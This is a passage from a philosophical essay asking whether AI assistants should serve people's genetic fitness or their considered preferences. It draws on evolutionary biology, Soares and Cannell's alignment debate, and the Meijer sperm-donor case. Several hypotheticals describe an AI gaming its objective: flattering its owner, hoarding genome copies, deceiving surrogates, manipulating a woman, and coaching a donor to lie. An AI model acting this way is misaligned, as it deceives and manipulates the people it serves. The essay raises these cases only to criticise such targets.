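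*Alignment by Socialization*, the 2026 paper that supplied the earlier example of a lineage choosing between two actions, also gives a way to measure the harm from a mismatch. Brennan and colleagues consider a setting that always rewards the first action, so the copies that always take it multiply fastest. If the lineage then moves to the setting of the earlier example, which rewards the second action in 20 per cent of generations, it lasts only five generations on average because it still always takes the first action.

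Smaller mismatches slow growth much less. In that example, a lineage grew fastest when 80 per cent of copies took the first action. Brennan and colleagues show that near the best share, doubling the distance from it roughly quadruples the loss of growth. By their formula, a lineage grows about 2.5 per cent more slowly per generation than the best one if its share is 70 per cent, and about 9 per cent more slowly if its share is 60 per cent. Selection against a slightly outdated disposition can therefore be weak, and the disposition may last a long time. These results are about idealised copies, and the paper's experiments used small neural networks, so neither shows how large any human mismatch is.

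### Can genes specify what a person values?

In the economists' models, selection can attach a reward to the well-being of kin as easily as to fruit. The AI researcher Alex Turner doubts this. He argues that the genome cannot directly specify the values people form around learned concepts, because the pattern of connections that represents a concept differs from one brain to the next. A child has to learn what a family is, for example, so no gene can contain an instruction to reward the pattern that will come to mean "my family is safe".

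On this view, genes can only build in responses to things the body can detect before any learning takes place. For example, they can connect the taste receptors for sugar to an inborn system that treats some stimuli as good and others as bad. The child then learns to value the things that lead to sugar, such as the bakery on the corner or a visit to her grandmother.

Geoffrey Miller, who defended describing genes as having revealed preferences, thinks this gives evolution too small a role. He replies that any theory of human values has to fit the long history of values in animals, from the first creatures with complex nervous systems to social primates. He also cites the psychologist William James, who held in 1890 that human intelligence depends on having more instincts than other animals.

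Miller endorsed a more detailed reply from another participant in the discussion, who argued that organisms without brains already seek food, avoid danger and reproduce, so genes could regulate these behaviors long before brains could learn. When brains evolved, genes could connect them to the older systems that monitor the body, without having to locate a concept of food in the brain. The animal would then learn for itself which things in the world end hunger.

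Turner agreed that evolution had not started from scratch, and said considerations like this made him less certain. But he did not see how signals from the body would help genes specify love for one's family. He thought genes might produce that love in another way, since relatives are usually close enough to see, hear and smell.

Some evidence supports that suggestion. Unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other, and a common explanation is that people lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in early childhood. For most of history those people were brothers and sisters. If the explanation is right, genes influence how people treat their siblings without specifying the concept of a sibling.

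Miller's argument makes it likely that inborn human values include more than a few tastes and pains, but it does not make an inborn desire for fitness more likely. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before Hamilton, and no known signal in the body increases with the number of a person's great-nephews. The closest desire many people have is a wish for children, which is also a proxy for fitness. People can satisfy it by adopting, and they often want no more than two children.

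### How far have wants and fitness parted?

Modern birth rates are the usual evidence that what people want now differs greatly from what would raise their fitness. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, in which fertility fell as incomes rose. People who could afford to raise more children had fewer and spent the money on other things.

The United Nations put world fertility at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from about five in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are now below that. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. At that rate, 100 women and 100 men would have 75 children and about 28 grandchildren. The United Nations estimated that about 870 million women used modern contraception in 2021, nearly half of all women between 15 and 49.

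The contraception figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those women were spacing births and went on to have as many children as they would have had anyway, perhaps with better chances for each. Birth rates are stronger evidence. Married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose members avoided contraception, had about ten children each in the first half of the twentieth century. Most couples today know how to conceive and have the food and medicine to raise more children than they do.

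Selection shaped our ancestors for fitness, but when their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal and instead invented condoms. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that an AI could likewise become far more capable without coming to share the goal its designers trained it for.

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares has the example backwards. Cannell thinks that evolution's measure of success, if it has one, must be something like the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He thinks it matters little that individuals do not consciously pursue fitness, and notes that the population grew even though condom-like devices have existed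 for at least 5,000 years. He adds that if intelligence usually broke the link between desire and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped having young, but we do not. He also points out that some people do care about having many descendants, and that the genes that incline them this way would spread if the other mechanisms that lead people to reproduce began to fail.

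One commenter objected that selection favours genes for becoming more common than their rivals, not for being numerous. Another showed that the two can conflict, using the example of a gene that harms everyone but gives its carriers an advantage over the others. If the gene reduces everyone's reproduction by 10 per cent but gives carriers 10 per cent more offspring than they would otherwise have, a population of 500 carriers and 500 others becomes 495 carriers and 450 others in the next generation. The population has shrunk to 945, but the carriers' share has risen from 50 to 52 per cent. The gene can keep spreading even if it eventually drives the species to extinction.

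Another participant thought that relative frequency was the wrong measure, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell himself replied that selection works on groups and species as well as on the genes within them. His critics agreed, but thought that selection within a species is much stronger. They accused him of taking an extreme result of the process and then declaring that the process had been optimizing for it all along, a method by which no outcome could count as a failure.

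The critics are right about how natural selection works, and their measure is also the relevant one for an AI that serves one person's genes. A woman with one child, in a population where the average is 2.3, passes on well under half as many copies of her genes as the average woman. This is true even in a population of eight billion. The population grew so large mainly because far fewer children died, not because people wanted more children, and it kept growing while births per woman fell by half.

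Cannell's argument is stronger against the claim that humans are a complete failure by evolutionary standards. Most people still have children, and most still want to survive, have sex and protect their families, so much of what they want would also help spread their genes. But the birth rates show that these wants no longer lead people to spread their genes as much as they could. Calling that "misaligned" is a stronger claim, because it suggests that evolution had a goal, and it had none if Sotala is right.

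The gap between what people want and what raises their fitness might also close. Some of Cannell's commenters expect groups with high birth rates to replace those with low ones, so that later generations will want more children or care less about sex for its own sake. Another doubts this, because birth rates have fallen in country after country as incomes rose, and customs change much faster than genes. Even if the first commenters are right, people who want large families would replace people who want small ones, and a couple who want one child today would still want one.

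## What are the reasons for serving the genes' interests?

When what a person wants conflicts with spreading her genes, an AI cannot serve both. Hardly anyone has argued that it should favor spreading her genes, though a few writers have come close.

### Who has come close to this view?

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who thinks genes have revealed preferences, comes closest to saying outright that AI should serve the genes' interests, though only in one sentence. In a 2022 essay about what AI owes to people's bodies, he notes that only the cells that become eggs and sperm can pass genes on. The rest of the body, including the brain, is an evolutionary dead end that exists to protect those cells and help copy their genes. He suggests that, from a long-term point of view, maybe AI systems should try to serve the interests of the "immortal germ-line replicators" and not only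 those of the brain. He leaves the idea for another essay and spends most of this one on keeping bodies safe and healthy.

The biologist Edward O. Wilson (not the Wilson who reviewed Okasha's book) made a firmer claim in *On Human Nature* (1978), though not about AI. He proposed that an ethics informed by biology should treat the survival of the human gene pool as a cardinal value. He meant the genes of the whole species, because sexual reproduction soon scatters any one person's genes. A person has up to 256 ancestors eight generations back, and each of them contributed, on average, less than a fifth of a chromosome. An AI that adopted Wilson's value would therefore have almost no reason to care how many children a particular man had.

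Kaufman (2013) reports that Wilson wanted to preserve the whole gene pool for now, because we understand so little about human genetics, but supported a renewed programme of eugenics once we know far more. People would then decide which genes to keep, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the genes' interests should override people's own.

The economist Robin Hanson, who worries about falling fertility, predicts in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He argues that this one abstract value would guide them better in varied and changing environments than our present mess of habits and desires. But he calls the prediction disturbing and expects it to hold for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, so he is not clearly arguing for serving the genes' interests. He later qualified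 the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*, where he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose professed values serve mainly to make a good impression. Our descendants might then pursue reproduction without consciously endorsing it, in which case an AI could not discover this goal by asking them what they wanted.

Hanson's more recent argument is about culture. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he argues that there are far fewer separate cultures than there were a few centuries ago, and that famine and war threaten them less. This has weakened selection between cultures, so harmful values can spread within them. Hanson takes low fertility as the clearest evidence of this. He seems to want societies to have values that help them last, but he isn't asking anyone to serve a particular person's genes, and a society can last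 even if many of its members have no children.

### Interests that nobody feels

Scurvy used to kill sailors on long voyages, after making their gums spongy and their teeth fall out. Researchers did not show definitively that a lack of vitamin C causes it until 1932, according to the North Coast Journal. Most mammals make their own vitamin C from glucose, but humans lack the last enzyme needed to do this.

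In *In Nature's Interests?* (1998), the philosopher Gary Varner argued that people have interests they neither feel nor know about. His example was sailors who needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it. They could not have asked for it, so an assistant that went only by their requests might not have provided it. If some interests do not depend on wants, perhaps an interest in spreading one's genes is among them.

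Someone who favours considered preferences can reply that the sailors wanted to live and would have wanted vitamin C if they had known what it did. That seems right, but the reply works less well for babies, who also got scurvy in the late nineteenth century when parents fed them heated milk. A baby has no considered view about living. Suppose, then, that Varner is right and we have some interests simply as living things.

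Varner used evolutionary history to define these interests. On his account, an organism has an interest in whatever its parts are for. A part is for some result if it produces that result and the organism has the part because the result helped its ancestors. For example, a sailor's body uses vitamin C to make collagen, a protein that strengthens gums and blood vessels. He can make collagen because sound blood vessels helped his ancestors. So he has an interest in sound blood vessels, and in vitamin C as a means to them.

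Fitness is part of this explanation, but it does not follow that the sailor has an interest in fitness. Vitamin C would do almost nothing to spread the genes of a sixty-five-year-old sailor with no living relatives and no prospect of having children, yet scurvy would be as bad for him as for a newly married man of twenty-five. The example supports serving the organism, and it supports serving the genes only when doing so also serves the organism.

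What spreads an organism's genes is not always good for the organism. In a drought, a plant may put all its energy into seeds and let its own leaves and roots die. This may be the best way to spread its genes, but it is natural to say that the plant sacrifices itself, which would make no sense if its own good consisted in reproducing. Buller describes a gene that spreads by disrupting the division of genes among sperm, much as the fruit fly's driving X does. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he matures. The gene exists because it disrupts this division, so disruption is its function on a simple evolutionary definition, but biologists do not call it a function. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed changing the definition so that a trait has a function only if it also helps a larger system that contains it, such as the organism. This excludes genes that gain at their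 carrier's expense, the cases in which an AI serving the genes would act differently from one serving the organism.

Defining interests by what helped an organism's ancestors can also lead to harm when conditions change. Suppose a plant evolved in a warm, wet climate, where it kept cool by losing a lot of water through its leaves. If the climate turns cool and dry, losing water is still what its leaf pores are for, but it may kill the plant. And if a chance mutation helped the plant keep its water, Varner's definition would not count this as in its interest, because it never helped an ancestor.

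Vasectomy is a better example than scurvy of a reason to serve the genes' interests. A man's sperm ducts evolved to carry sperm, so on Varner's account he has an interest in keeping them open, even if he wants them closed. We can resist this conclusion by asking how much such an interest matters.

The philosopher John Basl thinks that, by itself, it does not matter morally. His argument begins with a problem that Holm (2012) raised for Varner in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*. Holm imagines Arto, an organism that scientists design to sustain itself and reproduce. Arto has no history of natural selection, so on Varner's account it has no interests, even if it is identical to a natural organism. Holm concludes that we should base biological interests on an organism's ability to maintain itself. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts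 of Teleology*, Basl prefers to keep the appeal to selection and count a designer's choices as a kind of selection. On this view, the function of Arto's membrane is to filter because someone designed it to do so.

But if design is enough to give something interests, then a corkscrew has interests too. Basl uses this point against the view that every living thing matters morally, as Dunnington explains in *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of Basl's 2019 book of the same name. If weeds have a welfare because selection favoured plants that survived and reproduced, then corkscrews have one because people chose them to open bottles. Anyone who says that only natural selection counts would have to accept that weeds would have no ends if God had designed them. Basl concludes that this kind of welfare is not enough to give anything a moral claim on us, because otherwise corkscrews would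 have one too.

One could reply that a man's biological interests may matter even though a corkscrew's interests do not, because the man already matters morally. Basl's argument leaves this open. But the man presumably matters because he can feel and want things, which does not depend on his ancestry. Basl says that if a dog came into existence by chance, it would have no interests based on selection, but torturing it would still be bad. Varner gave biological interests some moral weight, but less than he gave desires. An assistant might therefore have a reason to remind the man what a vasectomy does to his body, but not to stop him from having one.

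### If wants are only a means, why not serve the end?

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book a taxi to the station so that she can catch the 9:15 train. A good assistant understands that the taxi is a means to catching the train, so it will look for a bus if there are no taxis, and it will not send a taxi if the train is cancelled.

People like food and sex because these appetites helped their ancestors reproduce. An AI that satisfies the appetites when doing so no longer leads to reproduction might seem as foolish as an assistant that books a taxi to the station after the train has been cancelled.

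The comparison is weak because catching the train is the woman's own aim, whereas people who want doughnuts are rarely trying to have descendants. Natural selection has no aims, but even when someone creates a want deliberately, their purpose can differ from that of the person who has it. Suppose a company, in order to make money, advertises running shoes so well that a man decides to buy a pair. An assistant that served the company's purpose instead of his would send the company his money without getting him the shoes.

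In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky writes that the meaning of chocolate is "between you and your moral philosophy". He likes the taste but wishes chocolate were less harmful, and he would accept a change to either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. Knowing how the taste for chocolate evolved might help someone make that change, but it doesn't settle what he should want.

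Hanson argues on Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that evolution would shape the impulses of a creature that acted on impulse, and the concept of the good in a creature that tried to choose what was good. In either case, we should expect what evolution shaped to have helped the creature's ancestors reproduce. So people who trust their own judgement about what is good cannot claim that evolution influenced their cravings but not their considered preferences.

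He may be right, but that is not a reason to serve the genes' interests. If an evolutionary origin discredits a judgement, it also discredits the judgement that we should serve our genes, which comes from the same evolved brains. Otherwise, the woman's judgement about her own life can stand. The ability to count presumably evolved too, but people don't check a sum by asking which answer would have helped their ancestors.

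Learning where a want came from can still change it. The man might lose interest in the shoes when he realises how the advertisement worked on him. Someone else might read about Hamilton's rule and decide to have five children. In both cases, the facts matter because of how the person responds to them. An assistant that told people these facts and then respected their response would serve their considered preferences.

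### Which target is easier to game?

An AI that aims to satisfy people can give them what they want or change what they want, and the second may be easier. If designers reward an assistant for its owner's reported contentment, it might learn to flatter her or to encourage wants that are easy to satisfy. Rewarding it for the number of her descendants seems safer, because flattery can't change that number, and birth records and DNA tests can confirm it. A designer worried about manipulation might therefore choose the genetic target without thinking that genes matter in themselves.

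But fitness can be gamed as well. Suppose an AI is told to make as many copies of a man's genes as possible. His genome has two sets of about 3.1 billion letters each. At two bits per letter, it takes up about 1.55 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte drive could hold more than 600 copies. The AI could fill warehouses with these drives without helping the man at all. If files don't count as copies, it could grow his cells in a laboratory. If the cells doubled every day, a single cell would become more than eight billion in 33 days.

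Henrietta Lacks, an American mother of five, died of cervical cancer in 1951 at the age of 31. Laboratories around the world have grown cells from her tumour ever since, and these cells contain far more copies of her genome, though altered ones, than all her descendants do. If the number of copies were what mattered, the tumour would have served her genes' interests better than her descendants have.

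A defender could object that natural selection favoured having descendants, not storing copies of a genome in freezers and on hard drives. But as with the vasectomy, we can't use the history of selection to choose between the two descriptions, because both fit our ancestors. Soares, in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an objector who says it is "ultimately nonsense" to ask whether evolution "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genome. Whether or not the objector is right, the designer of an AI has to choose which of the two it should promote.

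Suppose the designer counts only living children. The AI might then pay for hundreds of donor eggs and surrogate mothers, and leave the children with nobody to raise them. So the designer adds that someone must care for the children. The AI might next deceive women into becoming surrogates, so the designer adds that they must consent. Each rule makes the plan more acceptable, but the designer gets these rules from what people want for their children and themselves, not from the genes.

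Counting descendants is also slow, since a woman of thirty may not know for forty years how many grandchildren she will have. Until then, the AI would have to rely on its own forecasts, and if those were wrong or biased, nobody could check them against the births in time to correct its advice. Designers could count pregnancies instead, but a pregnancy is a proxy with the same kind of weakness as reported contentment.

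The genetic target also doesn't protect people from manipulation. If a woman wants no children and the AI aims to give her as many as possible, its obvious strategy is to change her mind. It could play on her fear of a lonely old age or keep introducing her to men who want large families. Changing her opinion would not in itself give her more descendants, but the AI could still do it as a means to that end.

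The original worry is right that people's reports of satisfaction need an outside check, but designers do not need to count descendants to get one. If a woman says she is delighted with her assistant while she is losing sleep, money and friends, those losses are a good reason to investigate, and they appear much sooner than any effect on how many grandchildren she has.

Soares also points out that parents probably would not stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes. Suppose a daughter could cure a fatal illness only by replacing all her DNA with a synthetic version that contained none of her parents' variants. Hardly any parent would hesitate to choose the cure. An AI that served the parents' genes would have no reason to favor it unless the daughter could help her relatives have children.

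### Is survival the condition of every other value?

Music, friendship and justice all need people, and there will be no people unless somebody has children. Wilson's cardinal value gets much of its appeal from this thought. Miller's word "immortal" suggests something similar, since a brain lasts for decades and a line of genes can last for millions of years. If lasting survival makes every other value possible, perhaps it should come first.

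Wilson went further and tied morality itself to survival. He wrote in *On Human Nature* that human behaviour is a roundabout way of keeping human genetic material intact, and that "morality has no other demonstrable ultimate function". He meant this as a biological finding, but the claim that we should value the gene pool is an ethical one. Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morals often move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Getting from Wilson's claim about biology to the ethical claim would require a premise such as "we ought to promote whatever morality evolved to promote".

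That premise is hard to accept. Favouritism towards relatives presumably evolved because it helped spread the genes relatives share, so an official who gave public jobs to his nephews could use the same premise to defend himself. We would still think he had done wrong, which suggests that we don't judge conduct by what our dispositions evolved to do.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised Wilson's ethics in *Vaulting Ambition* (1985), a book about the biology of human social behaviour. Kitcher accepts that evolution might explain how people came to have moral feelings, and that biological facts can matter to moral decisions when combined with values we already hold. For example, if we think children should not suffer, a discovery about what makes them ill gives us a new duty. But he denies that biology can supply new fundamental values on its own. Wilson's cardinal value would have to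 be a new fundamental value, unless he relies on something people already care about.

A defender of serving the genes' interests can argue that anyone who loves music already has a reason to want musicians in the future, and so to want humanity to survive. This argument starts from something the person already values, so it does not try to derive an *ought* from biology alone. I think it is the best argument in this group, but it supports much less than having AI learn what would spread people's genes.

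The music lover needs future people who care about music, but they need not be her descendants. She could do more for music by teaching a hundred pupils than by having a fourth child. Nor does something have to take priority over our values because they depend on it. Every value we have also depends on oxygen, but nobody thinks we should produce as much oxygen as possible, because more does not help once we have enough. Likewise, with eight billion people alive, one woman's decision not to have children does not endanger music.

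The human gene pool could survive even without the things that made its survival seem important. Suppose an AI could guarantee its future by keeping ten thousand people in a sealed colony, where they would breed on schedule and do nothing else. Wilson's cardinal value would be safe, but most people would regard the colony as a disaster. Durability alone doesn't make something valuable either, since a granite boulder can outlast any family.

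Hanson's work suggests a harder version of the argument, in which the danger is that people with other values will replace us. Suppose a tenth of a population is inclined to build bridges for everyone's benefit, and children take after their parents. If the builders have 1.8 children each while everyone else has 2, builders will be less than 4 per cent of the population after ten generations. Hanson asks whether civilization is better off with more such acts today if that means fewer in the future.

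The builders could teach other people's children to build bridges, but Hanson does not think that spreading one habit is enough. He gives the example of people who make the colour purple more common. If those people and their other habits are dying out, purple will eventually decline too. The same could happen to bridge-building if it always meant that the builders had fewer children.

A builder who cares about the distant future should take this seriously, and might decide to have a larger family. But that may not preserve bridge-building, because Hanson predicts that selection will eventually produce descendants who value reproduction above all, and they would build bridges only when it helped them reproduce. Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop or drastically slow evolution, which would take a strong government over all of civilization. He thinks this would risk slow decay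 and would not be worth it.

He also grants that people may not care much about evolutionary success and may be content to pursue their current values. They must then accept that fewer people in the future will act as they do. A woman who understands this and still wants one child has decided how much the distant future matters to her, and that selection will favour other people does not show that she chose wrongly.

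## What are the reasons for serving the person's own preferences?

Suppose a fertility clinic mixes up its samples, and a man who stored sperm there before an operation becomes the father of twenty children. The clinic never notices, and he dies without learning that the children exist. The mix-up does more to spread his genes than anything else in his life, but it doesn't seem to do him any good.

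The case for serving the person starts with the fact that an AI can make that person's life better or worse for them. Their genes can become more or less common, but neither outcome is good or bad for the genes, because genes don't feel or want anything.

### Who is better off?

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit in dividing theories of well-being into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* includes his definitions. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On objective list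 theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them.

A hedonist would say that the clinic's mistake did nothing for the man, since children he never heard of gave him no pleasure. An objective list with the usual items gives the same result, because he had no friendship with the children and no knowledge of them. On a desire theory, the answer depends on what he wanted, even though the number of copies of his genes is the same either way. The mistake gave him something he wanted if he had always wanted as many descendants as possible, known or unknown, but it made his life go worse without his knowing if he had hoped to have no children.

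Someone could add "having descendants" to the list of objective goods, since people can decide what belongs on it only by reflection and judgement. But imagine a second man whose life was exactly like the first man's, except that the clinic made no mistake. Hardly anyone would say the second man had a worse life. Many people do think a childless life lacks something, but they usually mean bringing up children, which adoptive parents do too.

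Perfectionists come closest to a biological standard. They hold that things are good for us because they perfect human nature, and reproduction seems as natural as anything people do. But Aristotle, who inspired this view, identified the human good with the activity characteristic of humans, which he took to be reasoning. He set aside nutrition and growth because plants share them, and the same reasoning would exclude reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions his argument on the grounds that someone can be a good example of humanity without doing what is best for himself.

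These theories all place the benefit in the person's life, but they don't all imply that an AI should give her what she wants. An AI guided by hedonism might connect a woman to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give her the experience of writing a great novel while she wrote nothing. If she would rather write a real novel, the AI needs a reason to follow her preference rather than maximize her pleasure.

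One reason to serve a person's own preferences is that she usually knows more than anyone else about what her life is like. Another is that it is her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose any interference in how they live. Some philosophers also think that something can make a person better off only if she favours it, or would if she were informed and rational. If they are right, spreading her genes benefits her only if she favours it or would under those conditions.

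These reasons carry less weight when her choices affect other people. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only her. But they say a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims.

### When spreading the genes kills the parent

What is good for a person often helps to spread her genes, so an AI that served the genes might still treat her well most of the time. The rest of the time it could treat her very badly, as other animals show. *Our rebellion against our genes* (2016) mentions that many species do things that kill them directly after mating. Kokanee, a kind of sockeye salmon that lives in lakes, usually die soon after they spawn, at about four years old. In 1961 the biologist O. H. Robertson reported that kokanee he had castrated when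 young lived much longer, some to the age of eight. Their bodies were able to live longer, but selection favoured fish that put all their energy into one spawning.

The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich builds an argument on this kind of conflict in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He thinks people exist because they once made good vehicles for copying genes ("vehicle" is Dawkins's word for a body that carries them). Most people, in his view, have this backwards and suppose that genes exist so that we can reproduce ourselves. If a gene spreads at a person's expense, as the driving X does in fruit flies, she acts against her own interests by helping it spread.

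A woman does not survive in her descendants. Stanovich points out that a child does not inherit its mother's consciousness, and that her genetic contribution soon dwindles. He quotes Dawkins's remark that Elizabeth II was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes. So an AI that spread a woman's genes would preserve little of her after a few generations.

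Stanovich borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose you want to see the distant future, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to protect it for centuries. You can't foresee every danger, so you make the robot able to think for itself. A larger machine then offers to guard the capsule for a hundred years in return for the robot's energy and parts. You would want the robot to accept, but if it has come to care about its own future, it has a reason to refuse. As Prospect magazine explains, the robot stands for you, and its designer stands for your genes.

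The story makes the case for serving the genes look stronger than it is. The sleeper in the capsule is a person who could die if the robot refused, so the robot faces a moral problem. If a woman declines to sacrifice herself for her genes, no one in the sleeper's position is harmed.

Stanovich also calls serving as survival machines "the ultimate purpose of humans in nature" and thinks we are right to recoil from it. But if natural selection has no aims, as Sotala argued, people have no such purpose and nothing to rebel against. The rest of Stanovich's argument still holds, because it requires only that what spreads a gene can harm the person who carries it.

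However, Stanovich warns that people may passively serve their genes' interests unless they reason about their goals and choose their own. If a man's sexual cravings keep wrecking his marriage, an AI that satisfied them would serve his felt preferences but might not help him live the life he wants. Stanovich's argument therefore supports serving preferences people have thought through more than serving their cravings.

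### Would anyone agree to be replaced?

Nate Soares, who asked whether parents would still love children who gave up their genomes, also asks a more drastic question: whether readers would agree to be killed now if something else would then use their atoms to spread their particular genes as effectively as those atoms could. Almost everyone would find this horrifying, though for someone who cared only about inclusive fitness it would be close to the best possible offer.

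Their refusal shows that they don't value fitness above everything else. An AI that saw parents working long hours for their children might infer that they want above all to spread their genes. Their answer to Soares would show that the AI had misunderstood them.

The refusal does not show that people care nothing about having descendants. A man who would refuse to die for his garden may still love it. The refusal might also show only that people don't want to die. Soares says he would happily be killed and replaced by something that used his atoms to pursue what he would want on reflection, so he objects to the replacement's goal and not just to dying. But he also says he would expect this replacement to bring him back before long, which makes the comparison less fair.

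Another of his examples does not involve death. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does the job this enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and does it with more foresight. If the change made you less attractive to potential partners, the person would adjust something else to make up for it. Your fitness would rise, but you would probably still say no.

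People's refusal of such offers doesn't by itself refute the view that an AI should serve their genes, because someone who holds that view would expect them to refuse, just as the robot refused to give up its parts. It is more useful to ask who would gain from the killing. The person would be dead, and the replacement might feel nothing. The extra children might have good lives, but if that is the reason for creating them, it shouldn't matter whose genes they carry.

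### The man with 550 children

Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who began donating sperm in 2007, is a real test case. Stichting Donorkind's *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2025), a court summons from a foundation that represents donor children, gives his opponents' account of what followed. By 2017, he had donated to eleven Dutch sperm banks and had 102 children in the Netherlands alone. He was put on the country's blacklist but kept donating abroad and privately. He has since put his total at 550 children, and other estimates go as high as 3,000.

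The foundation and one of the mothers took him to court, and on 28 April 2023 a court in The Hague barred him from donating to new prospective parents or advertising to them. DutchNews' *Dutch sperm donor who may have fathered 550 kids* (2023) reports that he also had to ask clinics to destroy his stored sperm, except any reserved for parents who already had a child by him. According to Stichting Donorkind, the court found that he had misled the parents, whose children now belonged to a network of hundreds of half-siblings that the families had not chosen. It also accepted that the children were likely to suffer, because they would find it hard to keep up relationships with so many half-siblings, might struggle with their sense of identity and had reason to fear accidental incest.

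Meijer is one of the most successful men alive at spreading his genes, with well over 200 times the average number of children. But if an AI urged every man to follow his example, they could not all succeed. Suppose 500 women in a city want a child by a donor. A single donor could father all 500 children, but if 1,000 men volunteer, they will have half a child each on average. That is still more than none, so an assistant trying to spread any one man's genes would have a reason to tell him to volunteer, and then to look for ways to get him more than his share.

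An AI serving Meijer's genes would have reason to suggest that he lie about how many children he has, if a false number would bring in more women and the risk of exposure was not too great. Stichting Donorkind states that prospective parents always asked him for this number because it was decisive for them. One mother says he told her in 2010 that he wanted to help five families. The AI could also advise him to donate abroad. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* (2025), an article in a Dutch law journal, notes that the Dutch law on donor conception, as amended in April 2025, does not prevent mass donation across borders.

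Most of what troubled the court would hardly matter to such an AI. Inbreeding would matter, because it can reduce the number of healthy grandchildren. But a child's confusion about who she is would count only if it affected how many children she later had.

Meijer did not present himself as a man trying to spread his genes. He argued that he had a personal right to decide whether to donate and that he was acting for the prospective parents, according to Above the Law (2023). NL Times reports that he told the court people unfairly saw him as "a mad bull with an urge to procreate". He also said that he wanted a family of his own, and that a previous relationship had ended partly because of his donations. "I was away a lot," he said. Stichting Donorkind quotes a 2010 email in which he wrote that he wanted children himself and that being a donor did not really fulfil that wish.

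So he could have hundreds of children and still lack the family he wanted. But his wishes did not always conflict with spreading his genes. Stichting Donorkind describes him as a great supporter of large families and of living in a "tribe" of blood relatives.

The case also shows a risk of serving preferences, because Meijer wanted to go on donating and an assistant that served only his wishes would have helped him. According to Above the Law, the court saw the dispute as a conflict between fundamental rights. An AI that serves one person needs limits that protect others, whether it serves his preferences or his genes. The choice between the two matters more for other men. Most men never donate sperm, and many would hate to have children they will never meet. An AI that served their preferences would leave them alone, whereas one that served their genes would keep trying to persuade them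 to donate.

### What if people choose badly?

Gabriel doubts that AI should follow revealed preferences, because people make choices that harm themselves and adapt to hardship. He also objects that people have preferences about how others should live. For example, an AI that automatically counted a man's wishes about his neighbours' sex lives could restrict the neighbours' freedom. Some people even want to hurt others, which is a further problem. The first two objections apply even when a choice affects nobody else.

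Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a very strong desire for more, and suffers badly without it. The drug is free and always available, so a person who starts taking it will have 365 more strong desires satisfied each year. If an AI simply added up satisfied desires, it should get everyone addicted.

Other choices go wrong because people know too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since he was very young. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and one of those lives might suit him better. But he has no idea what they would be like, so he stays in the monastery.

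Gabriel takes his point about hardship from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a girl's parents might take her out of school at twelve and marry her off at fifteen. At thirty, with eight children, she might say she is content, because she has never seen another life open to someone like her. An AI that relied on what she says would leave things as they are, and Gabriel warns that relying on such preferences could entrench discrimination.

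These are good objections to taking people's choices at face value, but an AI that served their genes would not handle the cases better. It would not object to Parfit's drug if the drug left fertility and survival unchanged. It would probably urge the monk to leave the monastery, since monks rarely have children, but it would give the same advice if he had returned after ten years as a cook and ten as a gardener, knowing exactly what he was giving up. It would have even less reason to help the woman with eight children, because by its standard her life has gone extremely well.

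Facts about the person can explain what went wrong in each case. *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* describes Stanovich's example of a heroin addict who wants heroin but, on reflection, would prefer not to want it. The monk lacked information, and the woman lacked both information and opportunities. Gabriel responds to the failures of revealed preference by considering informed preferences, then well-being and finally moral values. An AI may struggle to work out what someone would want if she were better informed, but that difficulty is no reason to turn to what would spread her genes.

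### If evolution shaped our values, can we trust them?

The woman's considered preferences come from an evolved brain too, and some philosophers think that evolution casts doubt on human values in general. Dale and Saad explain the idea with an example based on the philosopher Richard Joyce's work. Suppose a man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that someone gave him a pill to make him believe it. His belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But he no longer has a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection would likewise have given us our values whether or not they were correct.

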